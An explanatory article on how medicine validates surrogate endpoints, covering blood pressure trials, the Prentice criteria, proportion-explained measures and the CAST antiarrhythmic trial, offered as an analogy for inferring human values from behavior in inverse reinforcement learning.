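# Surrogate endpoint validation in medicine as an analogy for behavioral proxies of value

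## What are surrogate endpoints and behavioral proxies of value?

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that medical researchers use in place of the outcome that a treatment should change. Blood pressure is a familiar example. Doctors lower it mainly to prevent strokes and heart attacks, but a drug's effect on blood pressure shows within weeks, while its effect on strokes takes years to measure. Surrogate endpoint validation is the set of methods that statisticians and regulators use to decide whether such a substitution is safe. People who build AI systems make a similar substitution. They cannot directly measure what a person values, so they use recorded behavior such as choices, clicks or steering movements. A behavioral proxy is any measure that they build from such behavior to stand for what people value.

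### Trials, endpoints and treatment effects

A randomized trial assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison, often a placebo (an inactive pill that looks the same). This makes the groups alike on average, even in traits nobody recorded. If the groups later differ by more than chance can explain, the treatment is the likely cause.

Researchers decide beforehand what they will compare. They call it the endpoint, which the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), a shared vocabulary of the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, defines as a precisely specified variable that reflects an outcome of interest and that researchers analyze statistically to answer a particular question. "Better health" is not an endpoint. "Fatal or non-fatal stroke within five years" is. The treatment effect is then the average difference that the treatment makes to a measure,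 which a trial estimates as

treatment effect = average in the treated group − average in the comparison group.

This is a fact about groups. The trial cannot show what the drug did for any single patient, because each patient was in only one group.

The SHEP trial of the 1980s measured a treatment's effects on both blood pressure and strokes. *Prevention of stroke by antihypertensive drug treatment in older persons* (SHEP Cooperative Research Group, 1991) reported on 4,736 people aged 60 and over, selected from 447,921 screened. All had high systolic pressure, the upper of the two numbers in a reading. About half received a low dose of the diuretic chlorthalidone, with a second drug added if needed, and the rest received placebo. Over five years, systolic pressure averaged 143 mm Hg in the treated group and 155 in the placebo group. Strokes occurred in 5.2 of every 100 treated people and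 8.2 of every 100 on placebo. One randomization therefore yielded two treatment effects, 12 mm Hg lower pressure and 3 fewer strokes per 100 people. The paper also gave the effect on strokes as a relative risk of 0.64, calculated as a hazard ratio. A hazard ratio is the rate of an event among treated people who have not yet had it, divided by the same rate in the comparison group. When the event is harmful, a value below 1 favors the treatment.

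Stroke was the true endpoint in SHEP, the outcome the treatment was meant to change. In medicine, a true endpoint is some aspect of how a patient feels, functions or survives. It is also called a clinically meaningful endpoint or a patient-centered outcome. A surrogate endpoint substitutes for it. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, a surrogate is expected to predict the benefit of primary interest, based on other evidence, rather than measure it directly. Blood pressure was not a surrogate for stroke in SHEP, because the investigators counted the strokes. It becomes one when a later trial measures only blood pressure and someone uses the result to draw a conclusion about strokes.

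That happened in May 2026, when the US regulator, the FDA, approved baxdrostat (brand name Baxfendy), a drug that lowers blood pressure in a new way, by blocking production of the hormone aldosterone. AstraZeneca's announcement, *BAXFENDY approved in the US*, says the approval rested on a trial of 796 patients that measured its main result at 12 weeks. By then, systolic pressure had fallen 9.8 mm Hg more in the higher-dose group than in the placebo group. The drug's label says that lowering blood pressure reduces strokes and heart attacks, citing trials of many other drug classes, but adds that no controlled trial has demonstrated this benefit for baxdrostat. A doctor who prescribes it to prevent a stroke is therefore inferring the benefit from its effect on blood pressure and from trials of other drugs.

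Trial evidence supports this inference. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled the individual records of 344,716 people from 48 randomized trials. For every 5 mm Hg that treatment lowered systolic pressure, the hazard ratio for a major cardiovascular event was 0.91 in people with no earlier cardiovascular disease and 0.89 in people who had it. The risk of stroke fell by 13%. But whether blood pressure is a good surrogate depends on the true endpoint. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) drew on trials with about 500,000 patients in total and concluded that effects on blood pressure predict effects on stroke very well, effects on heart attack and death less well, and effects on heart failure poorly.

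### Why trials use surrogates

Trials that count strokes are expensive because they must enroll many patients and often follow them for years. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, collected 18 trials that compared blood pressure drugs with placebo or no treatment and recorded strokes. The trials enrolled between 825 and 17,354 people, and their average durations ranged from 1.1 to 8 years. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) explains that many things besides the treatment influence a true endpoint. These dilute the effect that a trial can expect to see, and a smaller effect takes more patients to detect. Trials also need more patients because strokes are rare. More than nine in ten SHEP participants, whether on drug or placebo, went five years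 without a stroke, whereas researchers could measure blood pressure in all of them.

A rough calculation gives the size of the saving. Suppose a trial should have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of people it needs in each group is about

n ≈ 10.5 × (V₁ + V₂) / D²,

where D is the expected difference between the groups, and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the endpoint within each group (for a yes-or-no event with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)). With SHEP's stroke rates of 8.2% and 5.2%, D is 0.03, the variances add up to about 0.125, and n comes to roughly 1,450 people per group, each followed for five years. For blood pressure, take SHEP's difference of 12 mm Hg and a standard deviation of 20 mm Hg between people, which is the spread that Adler and colleagues found at the start of their trials. Now n is about 60, and the trial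 can end after a few weeks. Real trials enroll more than these minimums, since they must allow for dropouts and for smaller effects than the investigators hoped for, but the ratio of about 25 to 1 explains most of the appeal.

Researchers also use surrogates for reasons other than cost. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) points to serious illnesses without an effective treatment, where a surrogate can bring a drug to patients sooner. It also points to illnesses that already have good drugs, such as high blood pressure, where it would be unethical to leave half of a trial's participants on placebo until enough of them had strokes.

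Surrogates allow shorter trials with fewer patients, but such trials collect little information about harm, even when the surrogate correctly predicts the benefit. Fleming and Powers argue that this makes drugs approved on surrogates more likely to show unacceptable safety problems after they reach the market.

### Predicting illness and judging a treatment

Many measurements that predict who will fall ill are useless for judging a treatment. A biomarker is any characteristic that doctors measure as an indicator of a biological process, such as the level of a protein in the blood. A risk biomarker indicates the potential for developing a disease in someone who does not have it, and a prognostic biomarker indicates how likely a patient who has the disease is to relapse or get worse. A surrogate endpoint, by contrast, has to support the claim that if a treatment changes the measure, the true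 endpoint will change too.

Fleming and Powers give an example from HIV. Pregnant women with low counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, are more likely to pass the infection to their babies. A doctor could raise the count late in pregnancy with the drug interleukin-2, but the risk to the baby would not change. The amount of virus in the mother's blood drives both the low count and the transmission, and the drug does not change that amount. The CD4 count is therefore a good warning sign of transmission but a bad measure of whether the drug prevents it.

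The same ambiguity is harder to spot among patients who are already receiving a treatment. Cancer patients whose tumors shrink live longer than those whose tumors do not. This may be because shrinking a tumor prolongs life, or because tumors shrink more often in stronger patients, who would have lived longer anyway. Many oncologists took the correlation to mean that a drug that shrinks more tumors will prolong more lives, but it would look the same under either explanation.

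This objection applied to blood pressure too. Surveys had long found more strokes among people with higher pressure, but, as *How Much Lowering of Blood Pressure Is Required to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* points out, a risk that appears in observational studies does not establish that lowering the pressure will reduce it. People with high pressure differ from others in many ways. Randomized trials such as SHEP showed that lowering blood pressure does reduce strokes. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack strongly predict death, but CAST, a trial of drugs that suppress them, found more deaths among the treated. Fleming and DeMets summarized the lesson as "A correlate does not a surrogate make", and the Prentice criteria of 1989 express it mathematically.

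### Inferring a reward function from behavior

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and the system learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. A designer can write the reward function for chess by counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, but nobody knows how to write one for "drive the way this passenger would like" or "recommend films this person will be glad to have seen".

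*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as observing an agent's actions in an environment and trying to infer the reward function that the agent is optimizing. The method takes demonstrations, which are records of the situations a person met and what the person did in each. From these it produces a reward function, the inferred reward, as an estimate of what the person values. Designers can then train a system to collect as much of the inferred reward as possible and let it act, possibly in situations that the demonstrations never covered.

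Between the input and the output stands an assumption about how values turn into behavior. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person becomes almost certain to pick the best option. If a viewer with β = 1 values a thriller at 2 and a comedy at 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the viewer picks the thriller. The inverse method starts with a record of choices, such as 73 thrillers in 100 evenings, and searches for values that make that record likely.

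It will find more than one answer. A gap of 1 between the films with β = 1 gives the same probabilities as a gap of 0.5 with β = 2. So does a viewer who prefers comedies but systematically chooses what they would like less. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, credit Armstrong and Mindermann with the general point that many pairs of a reward function and a planner (the procedure that turns rewards into actions) typically explain the same behavior, so behavior alone does not determine the reward. The assumption about the planner has to come from something other than the behavior, and it can be wrong in ordinary situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues imagine a film service whose user is still finding out what they like and tries several genres before settling on thrillers. A method that assumes the user knew their tastes from the start will mistake those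 experiments for preferences.

### Checking the fit

Researchers usually judge an inferred reward by its behavioral fit, which is how well it predicts or reproduces observed behavior, including behavior they held out when fitting it.

One check is the likelihood of held-out choices. Researchers fit the reward to part of the record and calculate the probability that the fitted model assigns to the remaining choices, usually as an average logarithm, (1/n) Σ log P(aᵢ | sᵢ), where values nearer zero are better. If the viewer picks 73 thrillers in another 100 evenings, the fitted model scores about −0.58, against −0.69 for a coin toss. A cruder check is how often the person took the option that the model ranks highest, which is 73% for the viewer. Researchers can also train a policy on the inferred reward and compare its behavior with the demonstrator's. For example, they can check whether a car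 that learned from a driver keeps the same distances and changes lanes about as often. This comparison is close to the goal of apprenticeship learning, a related method that looks for a reward function useful for matching what a human does, whether or not it is the human's own.

All of these compare behavior with behavior, because researchers cannot look up a person's true reward function. They know the true reward only in test settings, where they chose it. In such a setting, Schwarzer and colleagues hide the true reward from the inference method, train a policy on the reward it infers, and score that policy by the true reward.

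When the true reward is known, estimates of it can also be held to stricter standards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues order several by strength. The weakest requires only that the action that looks best under the estimate also does well under the true reward, while the strongest requires the estimate to match the true reward function exactly. They prove that if all one knows about a learner is that its average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks toward zero, a simple method meets the weakest standard, but no method can guarantee the strongest.

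Outside the test setting, there is no hidden original to score against. The developer of a film service has clicks and a model that predicts them well, much as a doctor prescribing baxdrostat has a 12-week blood pressure result. Both want to know about something else and must decide whether to act on the measure they have. That decision depends on when an easily observed measure can stand in for the one that matters.

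## When does a surrogate give the right verdict on a treatment?

In 1989 the journal *Statistics in Medicine* published three papers on surrogate endpoints, one each on cancer, heart disease and eye disease. All three described a surrogate as closely related to the true endpoint, although the heart disease paper warned that a statistical relationship was not enough by itself. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, responded that people comparing treatments need the comparison on the surrogate to settle the comparison on the true endpoint, and that a correlation does not guarantee this.

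Investigators in a trial start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the treatment makes no difference to the endpoint, and reject it if the groups differ by more than chance would readily produce. Prentice defined a surrogate as a response variable for which a test of no treatment effect is also a valid test of no treatment effect on the true endpoint. If cancer recurrence is a surrogate for death, for example, then a drug changes the death rate if and only if it changes the recurrence rate. The definition covers only whether a treatment has an effect. Prentice considered also requiring information about the size of the effect, but thought a qualitative link would be much easier to apply.

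### Two conditions and a proviso

Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) pointed out in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* that checking the definition directly would take many independent trials that measured both endpoints. Prentice derived conditions that researchers can examine in data from a single trial. He wrote them for death rates that vary over time. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992) gave a simpler version for a yes-or-no outcome in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, and the derivation takes only a few lines.

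Let Z be the group a patient is in, S the surrogate, and T the true endpoint, with T = 1 if the patient dies. The share of patients who die in a group is

P(T=1 | Z) = Σₛ P(T=1 | S=s, Z) · P(S=s | Z).

This is the death rate at each level of the surrogate, weighted by how many patients in the group are at that level. A treatment can change deaths by moving patients between levels or by changing the death rate within a level. Prentice's main condition rules out changes within a level:

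P(T=1 | S, Z) = P(T=1 | S).

Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, treated and untreated patients must die equally often. In statistical terms, the true endpoint (here, death) must be independent of treatment given the surrogate. If this holds, a treatment that does not change the surrogate cannot change deaths, because treatment is related to deaths only through the surrogate. A large enough trial that tests the surrogate will therefore not miss a treatment that works.

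The second condition is that the surrogate carries some information about the true endpoint, P(T=1 | S) ≠ P(T=1). Otherwise, deaths would stay the same however much a treatment shifted the surrogate.

For a surrogate with two values the conditions are sufficient. The difference in deaths between the groups becomes a simple product:

difference in deaths = (death rate when S=1 − death rate when S=0) × (difference between the groups in the share with S=1).

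The product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, and the second condition keeps the first factor away from zero.

Drug A in the table below is a hypothetical treatment for patients who have had their cancer surgically removed, with recurrence as the surrogate for death. The cancer returns in 40% of patients without the drug and 20% with it. In both groups, 50% of patients with a recurrence die, as do 10% of those without one. The death rate is therefore 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% without the drug and 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18% with it, a difference of 8 percentage points. The product of the 40-point difference in death rates between patients with and without a recurrence and the 0.2 reduction in recurrence is also 8 points. Drugs B and C show what happens when the main condition fails.

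| | Recurrence | Deaths among patients with recurrence | Deaths among patients without recurrence | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 40% | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| Drug A, acts on recurrence only | 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| Drug B, same but toxic | 20% | 50% | 20% | 26% |
| Drug C, acts only after recurrence | 40% | 25% | 10% | 16% |

Drug B halves recurrence but doesn't reduce total deaths, because its side effects kill as many patients as it saves. If it were slightly more toxic, it would produce the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome. Drug C saves more lives than drug A, but a trial that measured only recurrence would show no effect from drug C. How well recurrence predicts death in untreated patients doesn't depend on which drug is tested later.

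Surrogates with more than two values need a further proviso, which Prentice added to exclude effects that exactly cancel out. Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate the problem with a surrogate that has three levels, with death rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. These rates are the same in both groups, so both of Prentice's conditions hold. Of 500 untreated patients, 10% are at the lowest level, 60% in the middle and 30% at the highest. Treatment changes these shares to 30%, 20% and 50%. A trial of this size would easily detect such a shift, yet 56% of patients die in both groups, because the patients who moved down balance those who moved up. Prentice expected the proviso to be harmless in most cases but said that anyone relying on it must justify it from knowledge of how risk depends on the surrogate. The three requirements together still do not exclude the surrogate paradox. *Artificial intelligence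 surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that excluding it also requires guarantees of monotonicity, meaning roughly that more of the surrogate always goes with more (or always with less) of the outcome.

### Valid for which treatments?

Prentice's main condition includes the treatment, Z, so it can hold for one pair of treatments and fail for another. Prentice thought it impractical to seek a measure that could replace a true endpoint in every comparison. A series of blood pressure readings might serve as a surrogate for coronary heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. A good cholesterol drug prevents heart attacks while leaving blood pressure roughly unchanged, just as drug C leaves recurrence roughly unchanged. Similarly, smoking histories might be a fair way to compare educational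 programs meant to prevent lung cancer, but would be useless for comparing pills meant to prevent it.

He did allow that researchers who established a surrogate by comparing one screening program with no screening might reasonably use it for variations on that program. How far they can extend its use depends on biology, and the conditions themselves give no rule for it.

The main condition is hard to meet even for a single comparison, as Prentice showed with breast cancer screening. The US National Cancer Institute wanted to evaluate screening programs without waiting for deaths, and colleagues of his were studying whether a diagnosis of "advanced" breast cancer could stand in for death from the disease. A diagnosis might count as advanced if the tumor was at least 2 cm across and had spread to some lymph nodes. The main condition then creates two requirements that conflict. First, women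 without an advanced diagnosis must die of breast cancer equally often whether or not they had mammograms. In practice, the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough to include nearly every cancer that can kill, since otherwise screening could save women whose cancers never counted as advanced. Second, the same must be true of women with an advanced diagnosis. This requires a narrow definition, because a broad one would mix small, treatable tumors with large ones, and screening would change the mixture.

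Cancer recurrence after surgery has similar difficulties as a surrogate. Prentice noted that two treatments might lead to recurrences in different parts of the body, with different chances of survival, and that a treatment might affect deaths from causes other than the cancer. A more detailed surrogate, such as one that records where the cancer came back, can sometimes fix such problems. But investigators have to measure and defend each added detail.

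Prentice called himself "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints because of the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. The trial achieved important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol between its intervention and control groups, but not the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease. He suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to produce its full benefit and may never undo the earlier damage. A man who has just brought his blood pressure down to 130 would then have a higher risk than a man whose pressure was always 130. If so, the risk at a given surrogate value depends on how the patient reached it, which violates the main condition.

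### Testing the main condition

*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) lists the four Prentice criteria now commonly used. The treatment must significantly affect the surrogate, the treatment must significantly affect the true endpoint, the surrogate must significantly affect the true endpoint, and the surrogate must fully account for the treatment's effect on the true endpoint. The first three are ordinary significance tests, which a large enough trial can pass. The fourth is Prentice's main condition, and it reverses the usual logic of a test, because the surrogate passes when investigators find no significant treatment effect on the true endpoint after adjusting for the surrogate.

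Freedman and colleagues proposed a two-step procedure. Investigators first test whether the treatment effect differs between levels of the surrogate, since opposite effects at different levels could average out. If they find no difference, they test whether any treatment effect remains after adjusting for the surrogate. A significant result at either step is strong evidence against the surrogate, but a nonsignificant result may only mean that the trial was too small to detect an effect. Freedman and colleagues called this a weak form of validation, in which the data are "not inconsistent" with the condition.

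Researchers do use the weak form. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab, counts the fourth condition as satisfied when the treatment effect becomes statistically insignificant after adjustment, although it also applies three quantitative measures. But if the effect was barely significant to begin with, adjusting for a surrogate that explains only a modest part of it can make it insignificant, so that the surrogate appears to explain all of it.

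To get beyond pass or fail, Freedman and colleagues estimated how much of the treatment effect the surrogate accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (treatment effect adjusted for the surrogate / unadjusted treatment effect).

They measured effects as log odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. For drug A, the odds of death are 0.18/0.82 = 0.22 with the drug and 0.26/0.74 = 0.35 without it. The odds ratio is 0.62, and its logarithm is −0.47. Among patients with the same recurrence status, the drug makes no difference, so the adjusted effect is 0. The proportion explained is 1 − 0/(−0.47) = 100%.

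When Freedman and colleagues applied the method to real data, the result was very imprecise. The data came from a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, that followed 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol for an average of 7.4 years. Heart attacks or deaths from coronary heart disease occurred in 6.9% of the treated men and 8.8% of the men on placebo. The log odds ratio was −0.261. After adjustment for cholesterol at one year, it was −0.131 and no longer significant, so cholesterol explained an estimated 50% of the effect. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 7% to 591%, so cholesterol could have explained almost none of the benefit or all of it.

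The interval is so wide because the formula divides by the unadjusted treatment effect, which was only about 2.1 times its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation). Freedman and colleagues calculated that the effect should be at least four times its standard error before the proportion explained is worth estimating. For an effect as large as cholestyramine's, the trial would have needed roughly 13,000 men. Even then, a surrogate that explained the whole effect would have only about a 25% chance of being shown to explain more than three quarters of it. Buyse and Molenberghs added that someone who already knows the effect on the true endpoint that precisely has little need for a surrogate.

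Cholesterol might also have failed the test because of how it was measured. It varies a good deal within the same man, and Freedman and colleagues adjusted for a single measurement. Adjusting for a noisy measurement removes only part of what the underlying level explains, so some treatment effect would remain even if the condition held exactly. They also pointed out that total cholesterol may itself stand in for a particular type of cholesterol, and that a value at one year does not describe the following six years.

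The share of an effect that a surrogate explains also depends on the choice of scale. Suppose the odds ratio for some harmful exposure is 7.4 before adjusting for the surrogate and 2.7 after. The surrogate explains 50% of the effect on the log odds scale, but 73% if we measure excess odds (the odds ratio minus 1). Freedman and colleagues conceded that the choice is often somewhat arbitrary.

Despite its name, the proportion explained can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Taylor, Wang and Thiébaut (2005), in *Counterfactual Links to the Proportion of Treatment Effect Explained by a Surrogate*, use a version based on differences in risk. It multiplies the treatment's effect on the surrogate by the difference in outcome between surrogate levels in the control group, then divides by the treatment's effect on the outcome. For drug A this gives 0.2 × 40 / 8 = 1, as before. If the drug had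 half the toxicity of drug B, 15% of treated patients without a recurrence would die instead of 10%. Total deaths in the treated group would be 22%, the benefit would shrink to 4 points, and the proportion explained would be 0.2 × 40 / 4 = 2, because the fall in recurrence implies a benefit of 8 points, twice the actual benefit. For drug B, the benefit is zero, so the proportion is undefined.

Taylor and colleagues give three conditions that together keep the measure between 0 and 1. The treatment must not worsen the surrogate. Within each group, patients with better surrogate values must have outcomes at least as good as those with worse values. Treated patients must also do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value. Taylor and colleagues consider this last condition plausible but say it does not always hold. It fails when a drug has serious side effects that the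 surrogate does not reflect.

### Relative effect and adjusted association

Buyse and Molenberghs thought that the proportion explained combines two questions that researchers should ask separately. One is how the treatment's effect on the true endpoint compares in size with its effect on the surrogate. They called this ratio the relative effect:

relative effect = log odds ratio for the true endpoint / log odds ratio for the surrogate.

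The other, which they called the adjusted association, is how strongly the two endpoints are associated among patients who received the same treatment. It is a form of individual-level association, which is how well the surrogate predicts the true endpoint for individual patients.

For drug A, the odds of recurrence are 0.25 with the drug and 0.67 without it, a log odds ratio of −0.98. The log odds ratio for death is −0.47, so the relative effect is −0.47/−0.98 = 0.48. On the log odds scale, the drug's effect on deaths is about half its effect on recurrence, even though recurrence explains the whole effect on deaths. The adjusted association is an odds ratio of 9, since the odds of death are 1 for patients with a recurrence and 1/9 for those without.

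The relative effect can be used to predict a treatment's effect on deaths from its effect on the surrogate. If a related drug lowered recurrence from 40% to 30%, its log odds ratio for recurrence would be −0.44. Multiplying by 0.48 gives a predicted log odds ratio of −0.21 for deaths, which means about 22% of treated patients would die instead of 26%. This matches the direct calculation, 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%. For drug B, however, the same method would predict 18% deaths, which is far too low because the real figure is 26%.

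The eye trial that Buyse and Molenberghs used as their example shows how far the measures can diverge. It compared interferon with placebo in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The true endpoint was the loss of at least three lines on a vision chart after one year, and the candidate surrogate was the loss of at least two lines after six months. Interferon turned out to be harmful. At six months, 54% of the interferon group had lost at least two lines, against 37% on placebo, and at one year 54% had lost at least three, against 38%. The relative effect was 0.94, close to 1, and the adjusted association was an odds ratio of 18.5. The surrogate explained only 45% of the treatment effect, though most people looking at these figures would expect it to explain nearly all of it.

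The results within the surrogate groups show why. Among patients who had not lost two lines by six months, 23% of those on interferon had lost three lines by one year, against 14% of those on placebo. With so few patients this gap could easily be chance, and the adjusted treatment effect was not significant, so the surrogate passed Prentice's main condition in its weak form. The confidence intervals, −30% to 435% for the proportion explained and 0.20 to 3.15 for the relative effect, were too wide to be much help. Buyse and Molenberghs calculated that ten times as many patients with the same results would have narrowed them to 22–75% and 0.73–1.20. The surrogate would then have failed to explain the full effect but still usefully predicted its size.

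For measurements that follow a bell curve, with both endpoints on a standardized scale, the proportion explained equals the adjusted association, here a correlation, divided by the relative effect. A proportion of 50% can therefore come from a mediocre correlation of 0.5 with a relative effect of 1, or from a perfect correlation with a relative effect of 2. In the second case, the proportion explained makes the surrogate look only half useful, even though it predicts each patient's outcome exactly once we know the treatment.

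This separation is the most valuable part of their paper, because it shows that a precise estimate of the adjusted association can be falsely reassuring. That estimate depends on differences between patients, and even a modest trial has many patients. The relative effect depends on differences between treatments, and a single trial of two treatments provides only one such difference. Using the relative effect for another drug assumes that the ratio stays constant, which one trial cannot test. Buyse and Molenberghs concluded that validation will often need individual patient records from several trials.

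### Common causes of surrogate and outcome

Randomization alone does not justify reading the proportion explained as the share of the benefit that passes through the surrogate. On that reading, 100% would mean the drug saves lives by preventing recurrence. But the trial randomizes only who gets the drug, not whose cancer returns. Patients with and without a recurrence may differ in ways that also affect their survival, so comparing treated and untreated patients within each group can mislead.

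A drug with no toxicity could produce the same data as the drug with half the toxicity of drug B, where 22% of treated patients died and the proportion explained was 200%. Suppose that half of the patients have an aggressive cancer and half a mild one, and that nobody recorded which. Only aggressive cancers return. An aggressive cancer kills 50% of patients if it returns and 30% if it does not, and 6% of patients with a mild cancer die. Out of 100 untreated patients, 40 have a recurrence and 20 of them die. The other 60 are 10 aggressive and 50 mild cases, with 3 deaths in each group, so 6 of the 60 die, or 10%. The drug prevents 20 of the recurrences and does nothing else. Out of 100 treated patients, 20 have a recurrence and 10 of them die. The other 80 are 30 aggressive cases, with 9 deaths, and 50 mild cases, with 3 deaths, so 12 of the 80 die, or 15%.

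Every number the trial can record is the same as for the toxic drug, but here the entire benefit comes from preventing recurrences. The death rate among patients without a recurrence rises only because the drug has moved high-risk patients into that group, so the 15% is not a side effect. Preventing a recurrence cuts a patient's risk of death by 20 points, not the 40 one might infer from the data. Enrolling more patients would not show which explanation is right, because both would produce the same data.

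Taylor and colleagues studied the general problem by asking how each patient would have fared under either treatment and, where possible, with the surrogate held at a different value. For yes-or-no endpoints, they used a model from the statisticians Robins and Greenland that divides patients into 12 types, which leaves 11 unknown proportions when a trial can estimate only 6 quantities. They found that the proportion explained generally differs from the share of the effect that passes through the surrogate, sometimes substantially. The two agree under strong assumptions, for instance that treated patients who avoided a recurrence would have died as often as treated patients who had one, if they had also had a recurrence. The hidden aggressive cases violate this assumption. Excluding simulated cases that conflicted with what a trial can observe brought the two figures only slightly closer.

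Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, objected to the adjustment because standard methods of adjusting for something measured after treatment do not estimate causal effects. They proposed grouping patients by the values the surrogate would take with and without treatment. In the cancer example, one group would have a recurrence with or without the drug, another would have none either way, and a third would have one only without the drug. Treatment cannot change which group a patient belongs to, so comparing treated with untreated patients within a group is fair. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that on this account a surrogate is good only if the drug has no effect on deaths among patients whose recurrence it would not change. Investigators can observe only one of the two surrogate values for each patient, so they need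 further assumptions to work out which group each patient belongs to.

Methods that separate direct from indirect effects are now common, but analysts using them must still make many choices. *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation* (Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of the Prentice criteria on a trial of solanezumab, a drug against the amyloid protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. The researchers estimated how much of the drug's effect on cognitive decline passed through amyloid, varying the measures and adjustments within reasonable limits. The estimates were all close to zero, as one would expect from a drug that had shown no benefit, but the widths of their confidence intervals differed by a factor of up to 17.

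According to *Doubly-robust evaluation of high-dimensional surrogate markers* (2020), a surrogate may capture a treatment's effect on the outcome even if the effect does not operate through it. In Fleming and Powers's HIV example, the CD4 count fails as a surrogate for judging interleukin-2, but it might be a reasonable one for comparing antiviral drugs, which would change both the count and the risk to the baby by reducing the virus. Data from the antiviral trials would not reveal that the count fails for interleukin-2. Buyse and Molenberghs likewise warned that any surrogate, even one that has passed every formal test, becomes doubtful again when a new treatment works in a substantially different way from the old ones.

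## Which treatments improved a surrogate and harmed patients?

In five well-known cases, a treatment improved a measure that predicted illness, but patients did worse on at least one outcome that mattered to them. Doctors and statisticians retell these cases because the surrogates failed, so the cases show that such failures happen but can't be used to calculate how often. Calculating that would require a list of surrogates chosen before their trial results were known, which would also include successes such as blood pressure for stroke.

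### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. They are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly, and an extra beat can turn into a fast, disordered rhythm that kills. Doctors therefore expected suppressing the extra beats to save lives. Fleming and Powers report that more than 250,000 Americans a year received encainide or flecainide for this purpose, although nobody had yet shown that either drug prevented deaths.

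The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) ran that test on the drugs. It enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. The investigators first gave patients encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the extra beats subsided. The beats subsided in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients (75%), and the investigators randomized only those patients to a drug or a placebo. This design favored the surrogate, because a drug had already improved it in every randomized patient.

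The CAST *Preliminary report* (1989) recorded 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (7.7%) and 22 among 725 on placebo (3.0%), a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count, after a mean of 10 months, as 63 deaths among 755 treated patients and 26 among 743 on placebo. A standard calculation from those totals gives a relative risk of 2.4, with an interval of about 1.5 to 3.7. If ordinary patients faced the same risk as those in CAST, treating 250,000 of them for 10 months would have caused about 12,000 extra deaths, though nobody knows how similar the two groups were.

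Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 treated patients and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 treated patients and 5 on placebo. Yet the two groups had similar numbers of fainting episodes, new heart attacks and other events that patients survived, so a doctor following a treated patient would have had little warning.

The investigators tested moricizine further in a second trial, CAST-II. CAST had randomized patients only after they had tried a drug, so its comparison excluded anyone who died during the tryout. CAST-II compared the drug with placebo during the tryout as well. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), patients on moricizine had more cardiac deaths in their first two weeks than patients on placebo, and the investigators stopped that trial early too. The original CAST may therefore have missed some early harm.

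Randomization in CAST establishes that encainide and flecainide caused the extra deaths, but how they did so is still conjecture. Both drugs block the channels that let sodium into heart cells. *Ischemia-Related Subcellular Redistribution of Sodium Channels Enhances the Proarrhythmic Effect* describes a continuing controversy over whether the drugs killed by weakening the heart's pumping, by triggering lethal rhythms, or both. *Electrophysiological and anatomical factors determine arrhythmic risk in acute myocardial ischaemia* suggests that sodium channel blockers raise the risk of arrhythmia when heart muscle loses its blood supply again. The deaths are consistent with both mechanisms, since arrhythmia accounted for most of the excess, but 11 treated patients also died of shock after a new heart attack, against 3 on placebo.

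According to a National Academies history of surrogate endpoints, CAST was the first trial in which treatment improved a biomarker but left patients worse off. Within a few years, according to the same history, cardiologists rarely relied on surrogates and normally ran large trials that measured patient outcomes.

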